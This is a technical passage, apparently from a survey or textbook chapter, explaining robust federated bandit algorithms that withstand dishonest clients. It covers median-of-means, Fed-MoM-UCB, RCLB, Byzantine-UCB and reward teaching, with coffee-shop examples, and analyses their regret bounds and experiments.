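With five groups, the same three liars may spoil three of the five averages. The average is 0.45 in a spoiled group of four and 0.48 in a spoiled group of five, so the median falls below B's 0.5. The median stays safe if two liars land in the same group, but a random assignment puts all three in different groups about 55% of the time. To be safe under any assignment, the server needs more than twice as many groups as liars.

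A plain median of 21 reports withstands up to ten liars without any grouping, but grouping helps when honest reports are lopsided. If a third of the shops rate a blend 0.8 and the rest rate it 0.5, the average is 0.6, but the median is 0.5. Groups of three most often contain exactly one shop that gave the higher rating, and the median of many such group averages is 0.6.

When honest reports are symmetric around their average, the median of group averages is less accurate than the median of all reports, because each liar distorts the average of its whole group, including the honest reports in it. Suppose 21 reports are split into seven equal groups, the honest reports follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, and three liars in different groups report 0. The median of the group averages is then too low by about 0.03 on average, compared with about 0.01 for the median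 of all 21 reports.

### Finding the arm that is best on average

Demirel and colleagues apply this estimator to clients whose rewards differ. Each arm has a common average, and each client's own average for that arm deviates from it by a random amount that stays fixed. The typical size of these deviations is σ_c, and σ is the noise in single rewards. The clients want the arm with the highest common average, but no client can identify it from its own rewards alone if the deviations are large. The server knows σ, σ_c and an upper limit α on the fraction of dishonest clients, and α must be below one half.

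Their algorithm, Fed-MoM-UCB, recruits all its clients at the start and works in phases. In each phase, every client pulls each remaining arm until it has s rewards from it, then sends the server its averages. The server computes the median of group means for each arm and discards an arm if its estimate is at least 2E below the highest estimate, where

E = 2 · ( σ/√s + σ_c ) · √( (log 2 / B) · (3q − 4α) / (q − 2α) )

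B is the number of clients in a group, and q, which must exceed 2α, is the number of groups divided by the number of clients. The margin given here is a simplified form of the published one. The phases stop when one arm is left or E reaches a preset level, and the clients then pull the remaining arms equally often.

As the clients collect more rewards, σ/√s tends to zero, but σ_c does not. The margin E therefore never falls below a certain size, and the algorithm can guarantee to discard an arm only if its gap exceeds four times that size. Demirel and colleagues call this threshold the unavoidable error margin. They note that recruiting more clients doesn't lower it, because a larger cohort contains more liars and so needs more groups, which keeps the groups from growing.

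Part of this error is unavoidable, since a liar can always pose as an honest client with unusual rewards. But with σ_c = 0.01 and a fifth of the clients lying, the published margin is 0.139, about 14 times σ_c. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, the liars can shift a plain median of many long-run averages by only about 0.003 for each arm. The published margin is larger because it also has to cover lopsided deviations and because the proof is loose.

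In the regret theorem, pulling an arm is a mistake only if the arm's gap exceeds the margin plus a small allowance, and only the excess adds to the regret. The total regret of all clients, including a fixed penalty for each exchange between a client and the server, is then of order log T. The logarithm arises because the proof requires more clients for a longer run (89 for 50,000 rounds and 92 for 100,000 in the settings of the experiments), while the number of mistakes each client makes does not depend on T.

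Fed-MoM-UCB's margin E has no term that shrinks as the number of clients grows, so each client has to collect almost as many rewards as it would need for its own estimate. Cooperation lets the clients find the arm that is best on average, but it doesn't speed up their learning.

The server can choose how often to communicate. In the first experiment, reporting after every ten rewards per arm could take up to about 1,900 exchanges, while doubling s each time takes at most 15. Frequent reports let the server discard bad arms sooner, which gave lower regret when Demirel and colleagues left out the communication penalty. When they added a penalty of 1 per client for each exchange, doubling gave the lower total of regret and penalty. A single exchange is enough in principle, but in that experiment each client would first have to pull each of the ten arms about 19,000 times, almost four times the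 length of the run.

### What the experiments tested

Demirel and colleagues compared their algorithm, Fed-MoM-UCB, with Fed2-UCB, which takes plain averages and recruits new clients in every phase. The experiments used ten arms with common averages from 0.4 to 0.95, client deviations of 0.01 and 100 repetitions. When a fifth of the clients sent false reports, Fed2-UCB settled on a bad arm and had linear regret, although it recruited about 1,200 clients in one version and 16,700 in another. Fed-MoM-UCB used 89 clients and discarded all the arms that counted as mistakes.

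The lying clients in this test reported values between 0 and 0.1 for the three best arms and between 0.9 and 1 for the others. In a milder attack, they lied only about the three best arms. Fed2-UCB had lower regret than Fed-MoM-UCB when 20% of clients lied this way, but it failed when 25% did. This is because 20% liars lower the best arm's plain average from 0.95 to 0.77, just above the 0.75 of the best arm they report honestly, while 25% lower it to 0.725. A server that uses plain averages can therefore look reliable until the dishonest fraction passes a threshold, about 22% here.

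In both tests, the formula gave each client its own group at these dishonest fractions, so the experiments tested an ordinary median. Only a third experiment, with 10% dishonest clients, used groups of two or four. It compared three ways of choosing the number of groups, which required 123, 193 and 362 clients, and the version with the fewest clients had the lowest total cost.

None of the tests included clients that learn alone. In the first experiment, each client would lose about 2,000 in reward across all ten arms before Fed-MoM-UCB's elimination rule left only the best one. A lone UCB1 learner would lose about 830 by the rough count used earlier. Both estimates leave out chance error. The lone learner would also almost certainly find the right arm, because the deviations between clients were a tenth of the smallest gap between the best arm and any other. The algorithm would be more useful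 if clients differed so much that their own best arms were not the common best, but then the error margin would also be larger.

### Honest clients that look like liars

Large differences between clients make false reports harder to detect. Suppose head office wants to know whether a new blend is better than B, which averages 0.5 everywhere. Seven of the 21 shops report 0.9 for the new blend and fourteen report 0.35. If all the shops are honest, tastes differ between regions, the new blend averages 0.53 across the chain, and head office should choose it. If the seven are lying, the new blend averages 0.35 and B is better. Head office receives the same numbers in both cases, so no rule for combining them can choose correctly in both. The median is 0.35, which disregards a third of the chain if the seven are honest.

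The problem is worse when no two clients can sample the same arm. *Exploiting Heterogeneity in Robust Federated Best-Arm Identification* (Mitra, Pappas and Hassani, 2021) studies clients that each sample their own separate set of arms, such as robots that each search a different part of an area for a chemical leak. The aim is to identify the best arm with a chosen probability of success, rather than to minimize regret.

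In Fed-SEL, each client first finds the best of its own arms without communicating. It pulls all its remaining arms equally often and drops any arm whose average reward is too far below the highest. The clients then report on their best arms to the server, which compares them.

When no client lies, differences between clients reduce the communication needed. If shop 1 sells blends that average 0.60 and 0.55 and shop 2 sells blends that average 0.30 and 0.25, each shop needs thousands of ratings to tell which of its own two blends is better. By then, each knows its better blend's average so precisely that one report from each shop is enough to identify the best blend overall. Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove that Fed-SEL needs fewer exchanges the more the clients' arms differ in this sense, and in some cases only one.

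The same separation prevents the server from checking a report. If shop 2 claims an average of 0.95 for its best blend, no other shop can find out whether the blend is excellent or shop 2 is lying. Mitra and colleagues (2021) therefore rely on redundancy in the versions of their method that handle dishonest clients. Several clients must be able to sample the same arms, and comparing their reports can work only if most of those clients are honest. An honest majority in the whole group is not enough, because all the clients that can sample the best arm might be dishonest.

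### Arms described by their features

In a linear bandit, each arm has d numerical features. For a coffee blend, these might be its strength, acidity and price. The average reward of an arm is a weighted sum of its features, and the unknown weights are the same for all arms. A rating of one blend therefore also gives information about the others, and the learner estimates d weights instead of a separate average for every arm.

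Mitra, Adibi and colleagues (2022), in *Collaborative Linear Bandits with Adversarial Agents*, study M clients that face the same fixed arms, of which a fraction α below one half is dishonest. Their algorithm, RCLB, repeats the following steps:

1. The server lists the arms that could still be the best. It then works out how often the clients should pull each one to estimate all of them well with the fewest pulls.
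2. It divides these pulls equally among the clients.
3. Each client fits the weights to its own new rewards by least squares and sends them to the server.
4. For every listed arm, the server uses each client's weights to predict the arm's reward, and takes the median of the M predictions.
5. The server drops the arms whose median is more than 2γ below the highest one, halves the target error ε and starts again.

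The threshold γ is a constant times (1 + α√M)·ε, where ε is roughly the error of an estimate that pools all clients' data. A single client has only 1/M of the data, so its prediction is off by about √M·ε. Taking the median of many predictions removes most of this error, but the lying clients can shift the median by about α times one client's error, which gives the term α√M·ε.

The server takes medians of predicted rewards because combining the clients' weight vectors directly could add a factor of √d to the regret, as Mitra and colleagues (2022) explain.

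Up to logarithmic factors, each honest client's regret is of order

(α + 1/√M) · √(dT)

A client that learns alone has regret of order √(dT), so the term in brackets is the fraction of that regret that remains when clients cooperate. The table gives this fraction without constants and logarithmic factors.

| Dishonest fraction (α) | 20 clients | 100 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
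| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Adding clients helps little once M exceeds about 1/α², which is 100 clients when 10% are dishonest and 400 when 5% are. These figures describe the worst case, in which the best arms are almost equally good. For a fixed gap, working through the algorithm suggests that each client's regret shrinks to about the square of the share in the table. With 100 clients, ten of them dishonest, that would be 4% of a lone learner's regret.

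RCLB needs only on the order of log(MT) exchanges. A version for arms whose features change every round achieves the same order of regret, but it requires the server to choose the arm for all clients and collect their rewards every round.

### The price of a dishonest fraction

Mitra and colleagues (2022) prove that the term with α is unavoidable, because each client's worst-case regret is at least of order α√T however many clients there are. The proof covers policies under which the server gives every client the same arm in each round, which it can do without loss when all clients are honest. It assumes that each client is dishonest independently with probability α.

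The argument uses two situations that look identical to the server. In one, blend B's average rating is slightly above blend A's, and in the other it is slightly below. Each shop's ratings vary by chance, so a small difference in B's true average only slightly changes the distribution of the shops' records after T customers. If the difference is of order α/√T, a fraction α of dishonest shops can hide the change by supplying the records that would otherwise be missing. The server then sees the same distribution of reports in both situations and has to guess which blend is better. A wrong guess lowers the expected rating by order α/√T per round, for a total loss of order α√T over the run.

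With 10,000 customers, a standard deviation of 1 and α = 0.1, the liars can hide a difference of about 0.003 in B's average, according to the standard formula for the overlap of two normal distributions. More honest shops wouldn't help, because the number of liars grows in the same proportion. The absolute loss is small, since the differences that liars can hide shrink as each shop serves more customers. In the setting of Demirel and colleagues, by contrast, fixed differences between clients leave room for lies however much data they collect.

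The lower bound comes from a problem with two arms and has no factor for the number of features d, so the α term in RCLB's guarantee may be too large by a factor of √d. The bound also does not cover problems with a given, larger gap. Mitra and colleagues (2022) list these problems as an open question, along with clients whose rewards differ.

In simulations with 50 arms and five features, a version of the algorithm that averages predictions had linear regret when 10% of clients lied. RCLB's regret stayed sublinear and close to that of the averaging version without liars. It fell as the number of clients rose from 20 to 80, and with 100 clients and 10% liars it was well below the regret of clients that learned alone. In a second attack, the liars coordinated their reports so that the average of all weight vectors was the exact opposite of the true one, and a server using that average would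 rate the worst arm as the best. RCLB withstood this attack too.

### Clients that an attacker only reaches some of the time

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Linear Bandits* (Jadbabaie, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers a recommendation system in which each device has its own options in each round. All devices' options come from the same distribution, which may change over time. An attacker can attack some devices in some rounds, but more than half are never attacked. Every device's regret counts, but only in rounds when that device is not under attack.

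Their algorithm, Byzantine-UCB, divides the run into episodes of equal length:

1. The server sends all clients its current estimate of the weights and a matrix that records how thoroughly the clients have explored each combination of features.
2. In each round, a client applies the UCB rule to its options, with rewards predicted from the weights and bonuses calculated from the matrix.
3. At the end of the episode, the client sends two totals, one of the features it tried and one of those features multiplied by the rewards.
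4. The server adds these to the client's earlier totals and computes the geometric median across clients for each kind of total.
5. It adds a correction that keeps the matrix well behaved and solves for the new weights.

The geometric median of several vectors is the point with the smallest sum of distances to them. For single numbers, it is the ordinary median. If fewer than half of the vectors are false, they can't move the geometric median arbitrarily far from the honest ones.

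The total regret of N clients is of order d·N·T^(3/4), again up to logarithms, with about √T exchanges. This is d·T^(3/4) per client, which does not improve with the number of clients and is worse than the order d√T that a lone learner can achieve. After a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √T is 1,000. Judging by these bounds, a client that is never attacked has no reason to join.

The clients that gain from the server are those under attack part of the time. Suppose someone tampers with a shop's rating tablets on a random half of all days, making the better blend look worse by as much as it is really better. The shop's own data average out to no difference, so it cannot learn which blend is better. It keeps losing reward even on days without tampering, so its regret is linear. Jadbabaie and colleagues prove that this happens to any group whose members don't communicate. If the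 shop uses the server's estimate, the median of all shops protects it from its own false data.

| | RCLB | Byzantine-UCB |
|---|---|---|
| Options | the same fixed arms for all clients | new options for each client in each round |
| Regret per client | (α + 1/√M)·√(dT) | d·T^(3/4) |
| Exchanges with the server | order log(MT) | order √T |
| Whose regret counts | clients that are never dishonest | all clients, while nobody attacks them |

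The difference between T^(3/4) and √T comes mainly from the analysis of the median. In RCLB, the clients' predictions for an arm are normally distributed around the true value, so the error of their median shrinks as the group grows. Jadbabaie and colleagues bound the error of the geometric median by the typical distance between one client's totals and the average. This distance does not depend on the number of clients. They say they do not know whether T^(3/4) is the best possible.

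They also say the algorithm needs no knowledge of α. The median doesn't use α, but the correction and the bonus in their theorem contain the factor (2 − 2α)/(1 − 2α), so the server needs at least an upper bound on α to set them as the theorem requires. The factor is 2.25 when the dishonest fraction is 10% and 11 when it is 45%.

If the server knows that α is at most a quarter, it can take the geometric median of group means, using three times as many groups as potential liars. For three liars among 21 shops, that makes nine groups. The T^(3/4) term in the regret is then multiplied by α^(1/4), which falls slowly as α falls and is still 0.32 with 1% liars.

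Both algorithms communicate on a schedule that the clients can't change. Jadbabaie and colleagues point out that an attacked client could otherwise call for an exchange in every round. But long intervals between exchanges make privacy harder to protect. Their private version adds random noise to the totals so that no client can infer another's data, and the noise has to grow with the number of rounds each message covers.

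### A server that alters rewards on purpose

The attacks on UCB learners lower the rewards of every arm except a target. Shi, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits*, use the same mechanism to make clients cooperate. Their clients have different local rewards and maximise them with ordinary bandit algorithms, which the server cannot change. In one example, the goal is for the phones in a base station's area to settle on the channel that is best on average, but each phone looks for the best channel at its own location. The server sees each client's pull and reward, and can change the reward before the client receives it, as long as the changed reward stays between 0 and 1.

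Shi and colleagues note that if the server knew the best common arm, its task would be mathematically the same as a poisoning attack with that arm as the target. But the server has to find the arm first, and it can learn only from the arms the clients choose to pull. If it guesses, it may steer every client to a bad arm. It could instead replace each local reward with the arm's common reward, but it would then have to alter rewards in nearly every round.

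Their algorithm, Teaching-After-Learning, starts by changing every reward to 1. All arms then look equally good to a UCB client, which pulls them equally often, while the server records the true rewards and averages them across clients. The server stops this when one arm's lower confidence limit is at least as high as every other arm's upper limit. It then changes the other arms' rewards to 0 and leaves that arm's rewards unchanged. Zuo and colleagues' attacker also makes the agents explore for it when it does not know the ranking of the arms.

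Suppose 20 shops serve 100,000 customers each. Across the chain, blend A has an average rating of 0.6 and blend B 0.5, but the customers of one shop rate A 0.45 and B 0.65. By a rough calculation, the learning phase takes about 820 cups of each blend per shop. The shop's record then contains 820 perfect ratings for B, which the server has to outweigh with zeros. The shop serves about 1,400 more cups of B before it stops serving B for most of the remaining time. The total change to its ratings is about 1,650. Replacing each rating with the chain's would change them by about 15,000 in total over the same period.

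Shi and colleagues prove that, with UCB1 clients and fixed gaps, both the regret against the best common arm and the total change to the rewards are of order M log T. Earlier lower bounds for poisoning attacks imply that no server can achieve a better order. The guarantee requires the chosen arm to have a positive average reward at every client. It weakens sharply as that average approaches 0, because the other arms then look only slightly worse even when their rewards are set to 0.

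The false rewards depend on the clients' learning algorithm. For ε-greedy clients, which usually pull the arm with the best average and sometimes a random one, the proof uses rewards of 0 in both phases. Clients that use Thompson sampling, another common rule, may pull arms very unevenly when all rewards are 1. Shi and colleagues have no theorem for these clients, although the method worked with them in experiments. They also propose a second algorithm that discards arms one by one while still learning, which reduces the dependence on small gaps.

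Whether this use of the mechanism is benign depends on whose rewards matter. The shop in the example serves its customers a blend they like less and loses about 19,500 in its own ratings, and it is assumed to be unable to detect the changes. An intruder who took over the server would have the same power over all the clients, much like an attacker who controls the leader in DPE2.

The method also assumes that clients don't work against the server. In the learning phase, the server waits until every client has pulled every arm often enough. One client that never pulls a certain arm would keep all the others in this phase, where they pull good and bad arms equally often and the server alters every reward. The server chooses the common arm by taking a plain average of the clients' rewards, so anyone who could falsify a few clients' rewards before the server records them could decide which arm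 it teaches to everyone.
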